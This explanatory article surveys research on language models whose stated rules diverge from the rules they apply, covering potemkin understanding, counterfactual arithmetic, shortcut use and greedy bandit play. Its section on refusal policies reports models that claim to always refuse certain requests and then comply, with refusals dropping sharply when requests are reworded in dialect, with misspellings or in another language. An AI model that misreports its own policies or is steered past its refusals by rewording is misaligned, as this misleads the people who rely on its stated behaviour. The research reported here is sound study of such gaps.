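# Language models that state one rule and apply another

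## What it means to state a rule and to apply one

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. People ask such models both to state rules and to apply them, for example to define a haiku and then write one. A model that can do one can usually do the other, but researchers have found models that state the right rule and apply a different one, as well as models that do the reverse. Similarly, some patients with brain injuries name the correct rule in a card-sorting test but keep sorting by another. Any claim that stating and applying a rule depend on separate parts of a network or a brain requires an exact account of both.

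### Twenty strings and two rules

Take an invented case. A researcher shows a model a list of short strings, each with five words or numbers in it and the label True or False after it. True goes to the strings that contain a digit. The researcher asks for the rule, and the model answers that a string is True if it contains a digit, which is right. Then the researcher asks the model to label twenty new strings, with this result:

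| Strings | Example | Label under "contains a digit" | Label under "starts with a digit" | The model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a digit in first place | 7 lamp river stone goat | True | True | 5 True |
| 10 with a digit in third place or later | lamp river 7 stone goat | True | False | 1 True, 9 False |
| 5 with no digit | lamp river field stone goat | False | False | 5 False |

The model stated that a string must contain a digit, but labelled strings as if they had to start with one. The stated rule matches 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 of the model's labels, while "starts with a digit" matches 5 + 9 + 5 = 19.

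The evidence for this comes from the middle row, the only place where the two rules disagree. If the researcher had used only strings from the top and bottom rows, both rules would have matched every label, and the model would have appeared to follow its stated rule. The top row is still needed, because a model that answered False to everything would match "starts with a digit" on all ten middle strings. The five True labels in the top row rule that out. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the result, since a fair coin gives nine or more Falses in ten tosses with probability 11/1024, about 1 per cent.

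The same method works on rules of grammar. English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" A learner could take the rule to be "move the first auxiliary" or "move the auxiliary of the main clause", and both give the same result here. They give different results on "The dog that can swim will bark", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 79 networks with perfect accuracy on sentences where the two rules give the same result. On sentences where the results differ, the networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

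Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a benchmark from 29 rules for labelling strings, such as "contains a digit". They found that ordinary test strings fit more than one version of a rule. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", for example, only a string with "DOG" in it reveals whether capitals matter. So they also altered the strings in fifteen ways, such as misspelling a word or inserting an instruction to give a certain label. After further training on 300 ordinary examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 labelled every ordinary test string correctly for rules of the form "contains the word W". Its accuracy fell to 55 per cent with spaces inserted inside words, which is about what guessing would achieve, and to 0 with inserted instructions. Since guessing gets half the labels right, a score of 0 means that something other than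 the intended rule, presumably the inserted instruction, determined every label.

### Why no finite test settles the matter

"Starts with a digit" matches nineteen of the twenty labels, but other rules do at least as well. All ten middle strings had their digit in third place or later, so "has a digit among its first two words" matches the same nineteen. If the one middle string labelled True was also the only one of the ten with a 9 in it, then "starts with a digit or contains a 9" matches all twenty. The researcher can test these alternatives with new strings, some with a digit in second place and some with a late 9, but after every new batch, other rules will still fit the results. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that seems to use "contains the word 'lizard'" but in fact uses "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test string will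 contain unless somebody has already thought of it.

A person's past answers can fit more than one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, in which a person has never added a number as large as 57. Everything this person has done with the plus sign fits addition. It also fits "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so 68 + 57 comes to 5. Mistakes make it harder to tell which rule someone is following, because an answer that is wrong under one rule can be right under another. For example, the string with the late 9 is a mistake if the rule is "starts with a digit" but correct if the rule also mentions nines.

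David Lewis replied that some rules are more natural than others. He wrote that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", and the same is true of "starts with a digit or contains a 9". Paul Boghossian has objected that he can see no notion of naturalness that would cover both mathematical functions and physical properties. The dispute matters less for work on language models, because nobody has to decide what the model means by its labels. A researcher wants a simple description that keeps predicting those labels. Sherburn and colleagues set a practical bar of that kind, requiring the known rule to predict, say, 90 per cent of the model's answers on types of altered string that its training left out. However, a rule that is short in English may not be simple for a network, and a researcher who tries only short English rules will find only the best of those.

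### The two mismatches

The stated rule is the one a model or person gives in words, either freely or by choosing among written options. The applied rule is the one that best predicts what the model or person does across many cases. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's answer to a test case *x*. The agreement of a candidate rule *r* is the share of test cases for which *r*(*x*) = *m*(*x*), and the applied rule is the candidate with the highest agreement on cases that were not used to propose it. Without that last condition, a list of the model's past answers would count as the applied rule, even though it can't predict answers to new cases.

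Saying that a model applies a rule, in this sense, describes its behaviour and does not imply that the network contains the rule in any form. A model may label new strings by their similarity to strings it has already seen, and if similarity tracks the rule closely enough, the rule will predict the model's answers. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a study of text games with hidden rules, raises the possibility that some of its models' success came from retrieving earlier examples without working out a rule. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for human players.

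With a task whose correct rule the researcher knows, the stated and the applied rule can each be right or wrong:

| | Applied rule right | Applied rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated rule right** | Words and behaviour both fit the task | Stated but not applied |
| **Stated rule wrong** | Applied but not stated | Both wrong, in the same way or in different ways |

The model in the digit example belongs in the top right cell. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for real cases of this kind. The seven models tested defined concepts such as "haiku" or "Pareto optimality" correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but then often failed to recognise or produce instances. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch. Its models learned a concept from labelled examples and labelled new cases with 0.67 to 0.83 accuracy.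 When the researchers used the models' own statements of the concepts to label the same cases, accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.50 is chance.

In the bottom right cell, the stated and applied rules are both wrong, but they can still match. Mancoridis and colleagues imagine a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. That person will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one.

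Articulation accuracy is the share of cases in which the rule a model states matches the rule that predicts its behaviour. A model can therefore get credit for stating a rule the researcher never intended, provided it follows that rule. To check for such cases, Sherburn and colleagues read by hand 200 of the 480 free-form answers from one of their experiments. They found none, so in practice comparing the stated rule with the intended one gave the same result.

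### Prompts, runs and training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It reads the prompt, the text the user supplies, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then reads the longer text to compute the next one. In *Test, then Route* (2026), a prompt consists of a written rule (numbers greater than 5 go with "dog", all others with "cat"), eight worked examples and a new number, and the model answers with a single token.

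In-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. If a researcher later asks for the rule, a model that learned in context can still read the examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning the examples may be gone, and the model has to state the rule from its changed weights. A model may also write out its reasoning before its final answer, which is known as chain of thought. Each sentence of that reasoning becomes part of the text the model reads when it produces the next.

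Two separate prompts are two separate runs of the same weights, and nothing carries over from the first to the second unless the researcher pastes it in. If the researcher in the digit example asks for the rule in one prompt and the labels in another, the model can't see its stated rule while it labels. A mismatch is less surprising in a model than in a person, because the model's two runs only have to go differently, while a person would have to forget or ignore what they had just said. When the model states the rule and then gives the label in the same answer, the rule is part of the input from which it computes the label, so forgetting can't explain a mismatch.

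### Explanations to exclude first

Recitation is one cause of apparent mismatches. The internet holds many definitions of a haiku, and a model can reproduce one without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues would still count this as a failure. They argue that a good definition is strong evidence of understanding in people, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, but that the same inference fails for models. This is a fair criticism of using human exams to test models. It is weaker as evidence that a model has a rule and fails to use it, since a model that recites may never have had the rule in a usable form.

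Invented rules and labels make it harder for a model to succeed from prior knowledge alone. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, replaces labels such as "cat" with arbitrary ones such as "blorp", so that only the examples in the prompt can lead to the right answer. This is a better safeguard when testing the rule a model applies than when testing the rule it states. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that, even with their artificial rules, a correct statement might simply be the likeliest continuation of the text rather than a report of the rule the model applied. Their current method cannot distinguish the two, but they suggest that further tests of the model's behaviour or internal workings might.

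On long tasks, a model could have the right rule but lose track of it while applying it. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) gives models a set of word-replacement rules and a text of random words. The models make more mistakes as the number of instructions grows, and may also change words that no rule covers. Short strings and one-token answers leave less room for such mistakes, and a direct check is to give the model the correct rule and see whether it can apply it. When Liu and colleagues did this, accuracy rose substantially, so the models' poor results with their own stated concepts did not come from a general inability to apply a concept.

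The examples may also fit several rules. If every True string in the researcher's list had begun with its digit, "contains a digit" and "starts with a digit" would have been equally good inferences, and two runs could have settled on different ones without either being wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore checked that their examples, 100 or 200 per concept, fit only one candidate concept. Sherburn and colleagues solved their own puzzles by hand, needing at least sixteen examples, eight True and eight False, to work out every rule, and gave the models 32 or more.

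A model may have misread the question. Asked for "the pattern", it might describe what the strings have in common instead of what separates the True strings from the False ones, or count the word "seven" as a digit. Rewording the question or offering written options helps. Sherburn and colleagues tried several prompt formats, kept the one that gave the highest labelling accuracy, and told the models that the pattern was simple and explainable in plain English.

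Finally, the software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce True one time and False the next. Liu and colleagues and Sherburn and colleagues both had the software always take the most likely token when the models labelled strings, a setting known as temperature 0 or greedy decoding. This makes answers repeatable but hides how narrowly a model favoured one answer. For example, a model that gives True a probability of 51 per cent will answer True every time.

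### A different rule or no rule

A model can pass all these checks without stating one rule and applying another. Suppose a second model states "contains a digit" and then labels five of the ten middle strings True and five False, with no pattern. "Contains a digit" now matches fifteen of the twenty labels, and so does "starts with a digit". This model departs from its stated rule but applies no other rule. Testing both models on new strings would show the difference, because "starts with a digit" would still predict the first model's labels, while no rule would predict the second model's labels on strings where the two rules disagree.

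*Do It Right!* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, makes the same distinction between systematic errors, which share one cause, and random errors, which have no single cause. Error rates alone do not show which kind a model makes. Mancoridis and colleagues recognized this and tested whether their models had a stable but wrong idea of each concept. They asked a model for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it in a separate prompt whether that example was one. A model with a stable wrong rule should accept its own examples. The models contradicted themselves at widely varying rates, so at least some of the failures behind their high error rates came from inconsistency rather than the use of another rule.

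The direction of a model's errors is better evidence than their frequency that it is applying a different rule from the one it states. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) sorts the errors of poker-playing models into wrong inputs, borderline cases and misapplied rules. In one hand, the model restated its rule, which called for a raise because its estimate of 0.42 exceeded the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05, but then declined to raise, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules made up 33.4 per cent of the interpretable errors of Anthropic's Haiku model and 8.4 per cent of those of DeepSeek-Reasoner, so their share depends heavily on the model. But Haiku's departures from the rule it had just restated were consistently towards caution, whereas random failure would also have produced rash raises.

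## Explaining a rule in one prompt and using it in another

The simplest way to compare what a model says with what it does is to ask for a rule in one prompt and set a task that requires it in another. Mancoridis and colleagues did this with seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. When a model explains a rule correctly but fails the task, they call the failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

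### Why a correct definition should be enough

Because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, a few good questions can show whether a student understands it. For example, if the only mistake anyone made about haiku was to give the middle line eight syllables, one question about that line would be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set of questions a keystone.

An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any person whose interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must hold *f*\*. A language model may have an interpretation that no person has, so it can agree with *f*\* on every question in *S* and still differ from it elsewhere. Each text on which such a model differs from *f*\* is a potemkin.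 Exams written for people are therefore valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

The experiment uses definitions as keystones, meaning that it takes a correct definition as proof of understanding. However, some students can recite a definition without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model got credit only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed this test did only modestly better on ten further questions, so the result does not depend on accepting a definition alone.

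### The potemkin rate

Each of the seven models defined all 32 concepts, which gave 224 definitions. The researchers graded these themselves and accepted 211 (94.2 per cent). Three tasks then tested whether the models could use the concepts. In the first, a model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. In the second, it had to produce a new instance that met certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy. In the third, it had to change a text so that it fit the concept or stopped fitting it, for example by supplying the missing part of a haiku. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

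The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly about concepts it has defined correctly. On yes/no questions, the researchers doubled this share so that random guessing, which gets half of them wrong, would score 1. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5 per cent of the answers wrong, as would someone who knew 45 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. The rates for generating and editing are plain shares of wrong answers.

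| Model | Classifying: potemkin rate | Classifying: answers wrong | Generating: potemkin rate | Editing: potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27.0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
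| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33.0% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models got 27.5 per cent of the classifications and 40 per cent of the generated examples wrong. The potemkin rates make classifying look harder than generating because the classification rate doubles the share of wrong answers, giving 0.55. The doubling is a reasonable way to allow for lucky guesses, but a rate of 0.55 doesn't mean that most of the answers were wrong.

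The rates also lack a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that people might fail these tasks too with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. A measured human error rate on the same items would answer it better, especially for the Reddit posts, where even experts have to use judgment to decide whether a stranger's account shows a bias.

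### Models that disagree with themselves

The researchers calculated an incoherence score to measure how often models contradict themselves about their own examples. A model contradicts itself if it writes a text as an example of a concept and then, in a new prompt, denies that it is one, or if it writes a text as a non-example and then calls it an example. The score is the share of such cases, again doubled so that 1 means chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and Claude-3.5 scored 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, scored only 0.04 and 0.03.

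DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time, yet it misclassified 23.5 per cent of the examples that people had written or collected. A model that states one rule and steadily applies another would produce this pattern, but so would a model that writes easy textbook examples, recognises them, and misclassifies harder ones. The researchers counted R1's errors but did not look for a rule that would predict them, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

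Their second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it is right, it writes five new questions on the same concept and answers each one, sometimes correctly and sometimes with a slight deliberate mistake. The same model then grades those answers in fresh prompts, and each grade that doesn't match what the answer was meant to be counts as a potemkin. The average rate over nine models was 0.62. Because the rate is doubled, this means that about 31 per cent of the grades didn't match. The reasoning models had no clear advantage. o3-mini scored 0.66 and R1 0.50, while Claude-3.5 had the lowest rate, 0.36.

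Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, because the procedure misses mistakes that a model makes both when it answers and when it grades. In one of their examples, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents, but not grandparents, are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that they were third cousins. This is right, because their closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. But when Claude graded this answer, it marked it wrong. So the procedure puts a lower bound on how often a model errs in at least one of the two prompts, which can be well above the share of its answers that are wrong. A badly worded question, or a "slight mistake" that isn't actually a mistake, would also raise the rate.

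### What a gap between two prompts can show

The potemkin results are good evidence that, for the models tested, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether the model would use the concept correctly, whatever the cause. The cause of any single failure is harder to identify. The model may not have recalled the rule when it was given the example, may have recalled it and then followed something else, or may never have had the rule in a form it could use. Two outputs from two runs aren't enough to distinguish between these causes, although some researchers describe such failures as a kind of "split-brain" condition.

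Giving the models the correct definition along with the task, as Liu and colleagues did with their concepts, would help show whether the models fail to retrieve the rule or fail to apply it. The errors would disappear if the trouble were only in retrieval. An older line of experiments includes this control, because it changes the rules of a familiar task and states the change every time.

### Adding in base nine

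In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed one assumption in each. Programs had to run in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. Chess games began with the knights and bishops swapped. In the arithmetic task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16.

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10. In 27 + 62, the last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The first digits and the carry, 2 + 6 + 1, also add up to nine, which gives another 0 and a carry of 1, so the answer is 100. As a check, the two numbers are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum, 81, is 100 in base 9. Someone who adds in base 10 by habit gets 89, which can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9.

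A model could get this wrong simply because it had not understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, which gave the same instruction but asked only for the next whole number after a given one. They acknowledged that they had designed these checks by intuition. A model that follows 18 with 20 has taken account of the base. The check does not ask the model to state how addition works in base 9, so a model that passes it and then answers 89 has applied two conflicting rules, which is slightly different from stating one rule and applying another.

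GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. A drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model was adding in base 10. The wrong answers also have to match the base-10 sums, on problems where the two bases give different results. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in bases 10, 11 and 16, so it can reveal base-10 addition when the model is asked to use base 8 (where the answer is 111) or base 9, but not base 11 or 16.

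Researchers still use the task. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs ordinary sums with sums in other bases, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8. But the 2023 scores are weak evidence about models that developers have since trained to write out long calculations before answering.

### Comparing rivers by fame and word order

Of these studies, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) best identifies the rule a model applies. The researchers asked ten openly available models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (weights), simple questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. In separate prompts they asked for the numbers themselves, such as each river's length in kilometres. The questions covered ten subjects, from the heights of buildings to the heat of peppers, and the researchers asked about each pair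 in twelve ways, including both orders of the two names.

Anyone who understands the question knows to pick the item with the larger number, though nobody asked the models to state this rule. The models would have been right more often if they had applied it to their own numbers instead of answering directly. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than chance.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They kept the most confident of three numerical estimates for each item, and when a reply contained several numbers, their software took the one closest to the truth. Both choices favour the numerical estimates over the direct answers, though they seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

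Lehmann and colleagues then asked whether the models were instead choosing the name in a certain position, the more famous name (judged by page views), or the name whose typical contexts resemble those of words like "longest". These shortcuts often give the right answer, since famous rivers tend to be long. So the researchers built a set of questions in which each shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. Word order had the largest effect. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose.

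They also trained a simple statistical model to predict each language model's choices from the three shortcuts alone, and tested it on choices it had not seen. Comparing its predictions with the language model's own numbers sorts every choice into one of four groups:

| Choice fits the model's own numbers | Choice fits the shortcuts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model compared the numbers |
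| No | Yes | The model used a shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| No | No | Noise, or a rule nobody has thought of |

For the smallest models, the shortcuts predicted the choices better than the numbers did. The larger models mostly followed their numbers, and did so more often when the numbers were accurate and far apart. To break the ties in the "either" group, the researchers swapped the two names and asked again. In about 30 per cent of these cases the model kept its answer even though the shortcuts now predicted the other one, which suggests it had been using the numbers.

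This is much stronger evidence than an error count, because it shows which choices the models tend to make when they depart from the rule. It still does not fully describe the rule they apply. The shortcut predictor matched between 59 and 70 per cent of each model's choices on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the 90 per cent that Sherburn and colleagues suggested as a practical threshold.

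The researchers also let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Accuracy and agreement with the models' own numbers both rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, but agreement remained well short of complete, partly because a model could retrieve different numbers when it reasoned. Asked directly for heights, the largest Qwen3 model gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier, which would make Grand Colombier lower. Asked which was lower, it reasoned with heights of about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis (the real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres). The model applied the right rule to different numbers, but a comparison of the two prompts would count this as a mismatch. In other cases, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then write down numbers to support it.

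### Spotting a faulty question and answering it anyway

Sometimes two prompts differ in what they ask the model to do. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 science questions from about a hundred students. Each question had a fatal flaw, such as a false premise or a missing quantity. The researchers tested older models, including GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B, on 1,000 of the questions.

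When the prompt asked whether the question had a problem, Qwen answered correctly for 95.0 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 for 88.1 per cent. When the prompt asked only for an answer, Qwen pointed out the problem in 10.8 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 34.9 per cent. In one question, Jake held 561 of a pack's 543 club cards and returned 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93, though its answer to the other prompt was that the numbers made no sense.

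The gap is large, but every question in the test set was faulty, so a model that called every question faulty would score 100 per cent. The high scores may therefore partly reflect a readiness to agree that there is a problem. The low scores also reflect more than a failure to notice flaws. In about a quarter of the 646 GPT-4 failures that the researchers read, the model had answered a sensible part of a flawed question, which a person might also do out of politeness. Adding a request to explain any problem that prevented an answer raised Qwen's score to 40.1 per cent and GPT-4's to 48.6. Much of the gap remained despite this clear hint, so politeness is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the researchers compared two kinds of judgement on the same question and never asked a model to state a rule.

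### Models' own rules for refusing requests

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, gave four models a list of 45 kinds of harmful request and asked them when they would refuse each kind, what exceptions they made, and whether the wording of a request mattered. Another model sorted the replies into absolute rules (always refuse), conditional rules (refuse unless certain conditions hold), adaptive rules (both conditions and wording matter), and replies too vague to test. Mittal then sent the four models actual requests in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched their stated rules.

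| Model | Absolute rules, out of 45 | Behaviour matching the stated rules | Harmful requests refused, original wording | Harmful requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

In most of the mismatches, a model had claimed it would always refuse and then complied. DeepSeek, for example, stated that it refused all requests for religious proselytising. But when asked for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment, it wrote one, and it complied with all ten of the original requests in that category.

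It seems doubtful that DeepSeek ever had such a rule. Mittal's prompt asked about its "safety policy" for the category, which suggests that the category is dangerous, and she acknowledges that her questions may have pushed models towards stricter statements than they would otherwise make. This is a general weakness of asking for a rule in a separate prompt, because the question can lead the model to produce a rule it didn't already have. It may still be worth checking whether a model follows its stated policy, since developers and users may rely on it, but a model that fails to do so has not necessarily broken a rule it had before it was asked.

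The last two columns show that refusals fell by between 19 and 52 percentage points when the same requests were reworded in dialect, with misspellings or in another language. The rule that best predicts these refusals must therefore include features of the wording, even though DeepSeek and Llama stated for most categories that wording made no difference. Rewordings made up 9,000 of the 9,450 harmful requests, so the matching scores mostly measure behaviour on them. The scores would have been higher on the original wording alone.

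OpenAI's o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the four, followed its rules most closely, but its score leaves out 13 of the 45 categories because it gave no testable rule for them, often replying only that it couldn't share one. When Mittal counted those categories against it, its score fell from 0.800 to 0.568, close to GPT-4.1's. She also counted requests blocked by the hosting company's content filter as refusals, although the filter is separate from the model. She said she chose DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort the rules because it was not one of the models tested, but it was. This probably had little effect, since GPT-4o agreed with 95.6 per cent of its labels for each of the three models other than o4-mini, including DeepSeek itself, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

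### Identifying a strategy and playing by it

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by showing them records of rock-paper-scissors games and asking which strategies the two players were using. The prompt listed the possible strategies. Some players chose at random with fixed odds, while others reacted to their opponent's last move by copying it, playing the move that would have beaten it, or playing the move that would have lost to it. If the opponent has just played paper, these three reactions are paper, scissors and rock, so a single move is enough to tell the three rules apart.

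The models also had to continue the game for 1,000 rounds. Since an early mistake can cause later ones, the researchers ran a separate test in which the model saw the true record of the game and only had to give the next move. Random guessing is wrong two-thirds of the time, so the last column below divides each model's error rate by two-thirds to make it comparable to the potemkin rate for yes/no questions.

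| Model | Next move right, all cases | Next move right, strategy correctly identified | Errors relative to guessing, strategy correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat mode | 52.5% | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2% | 70.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 89.5% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning mode | 93.3% | 97.2% | 0.04 |

A DeepSeek model from 2026 could pick the right strategy from a list and then get a third of the next moves wrong, under a rule that takes one line to write. In its reasoning mode, the same model got almost all of them right. This is the clearest sign in these studies that reasoning narrows the gap, though it did not do so for GPT-5-mini. The 0.04 here can't be compared with DeepSeek-R1's 0.47 on literary and psychological concepts to measure progress, because the tasks are too different.

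In the main experiment, the model named the strategies and continued the game in the same task, so the design is not a pure case of separate prompts. Even so, some models that named the wrong strategy made moves that fit the right one more often than expected by chance. This may be partly because the wrong strategy often behaved similarly to the right one. Conversely, DeepSeek in reasoning mode still identified strategies well when the rules depended on the last two rounds instead of one, but it broke those rules more often when it had to play by them. Most of its moves still fit the rule, so the violations look like slips rather than the use of another rule.

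All seven models tested on identification got worse at recognising the random players when the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds. A standard statistical method identified every player at every record length, so the models failed to extract information that was in the prompt.

In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the game with sequences of the letters A, B and C, in which the odds of the next letter depend on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. Half of the prompts included the rule and its probabilities. The models mostly used up to four letters of history well, but most of them did much worse at eight, and including the rule did not reliably prevent this. However, a complete table for eight letters of history has 6,561 rows, and losing one's place in such a table is different from stating a short rule and breaking it. Experiments that ask a model to state a rule and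 apply it in a single answer, such as those with bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs), can test short rules in the same way.

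## Stating the rule and breaking it in the same answer

When a model states a rule and acts in the same answer, a wrong action can't come from forgetting the rule or from interpreting the question differently in two runs. A researcher can also ask for the calculation and check whether the model worked out the right action for that case before taking a different one. But the model may still lose its place in a long task, and its action need not depend on what it has just written.

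### The knowing-doing gap

Two papers from late 2024 found that language models often fail to use what they know when they play games. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tested models on six games and called this failure the knowing-doing gap. The models coped with the easier games but came nowhere near solving NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo et al., 2024) filled prompts of up to a million tokens with demonstrations, sometimes hundreds of complete games. The models often still fell short of expert play, although they had factual knowledge of the right strategies.

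Long games are a poor way to measure this gap, because a bad move can also come from misreading the board, a weak plan or an earlier mistake. A cleaner measure is the share of cases in which a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. This requires a task in which a short calculation gives the right action.

### A bandit player that writes down infinity

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in the study of decisions, in which a player chooses among a set of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average that the player doesn't know, and the player has a fixed number of presses to collect as much as possible. A player who always presses the best button so far may never discover a better one, but one who keeps trying the others wastes presses on bad ones.

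The Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule balances the two. It gives each button a score, and the player presses the button with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried, and it shrinks as *n* grows. For a button the player has never pressed, *n* is 0 and the bonus is infinite. A player who follows the rule therefore presses every button once before the averages matter.

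The researchers instructed Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score (approximately if necessary), and choose according to those scores. The model played 64 games of 50 steps, with up to 2,048 tokens per step. They then extracted the scores from its written reasoning and compared them with the true ones. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest written score also had the highest true score, because the model was poor at square roots and logarithms but usually ranked the buttons correctly.

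In the printed example, the model had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times. The last column below gives the formula's exact results for the rewards in that example.

| Button | Times pressed | Score the model wrote | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| Each of the others | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The model wrote that it should choose the button with the highest score, and it gave the untried buttons a score of infinity. In the next line, it wrote that green had the highest score, and it pressed green. It then explained that untried buttons had a high priority, but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

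Schmied and colleagues report that, over all the games, 87 per cent of the model's calculations pointed to the right button. In those cases, the model pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives different figures elsewhere, with 64 per cent instead of 58 in the introduction and 89 per cent instead of 87 in an appendix.

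Part of the confusion may be over what the percentages are shares of. The 87 per cent is the sum of one row of a table. If 58 and 21 are entries in that row, they are shares of all steps, and the model pressed the best tried button in 67 per cent (58/87) of the cases with a correct calculation and the right button in 24 per cent. Either way, it chose the best tried button almost three times as often as the right one.

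Every error in the 58 per cent came at a step where the model had left at least one button untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best button overall, and the researchers counted that choice as correct. A model that never tries the last few buttons stays in the first situation until the game ends, so one omission can produce dozens of errors. The untried buttons also make the correct calculations less impressive, since at these steps the model only had to give infinity to a button it had never pressed.

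The errors are unusually regular. The rule "press the button with the highest score among those already tried" accounts for most of the model's choices, and it differs by one clause from the rule the model wrote down. This is a nearly pure case of stating one rule and applying another. The calculation is short and the model has already written it out, so the length of the work is unlikely to explain the errors.

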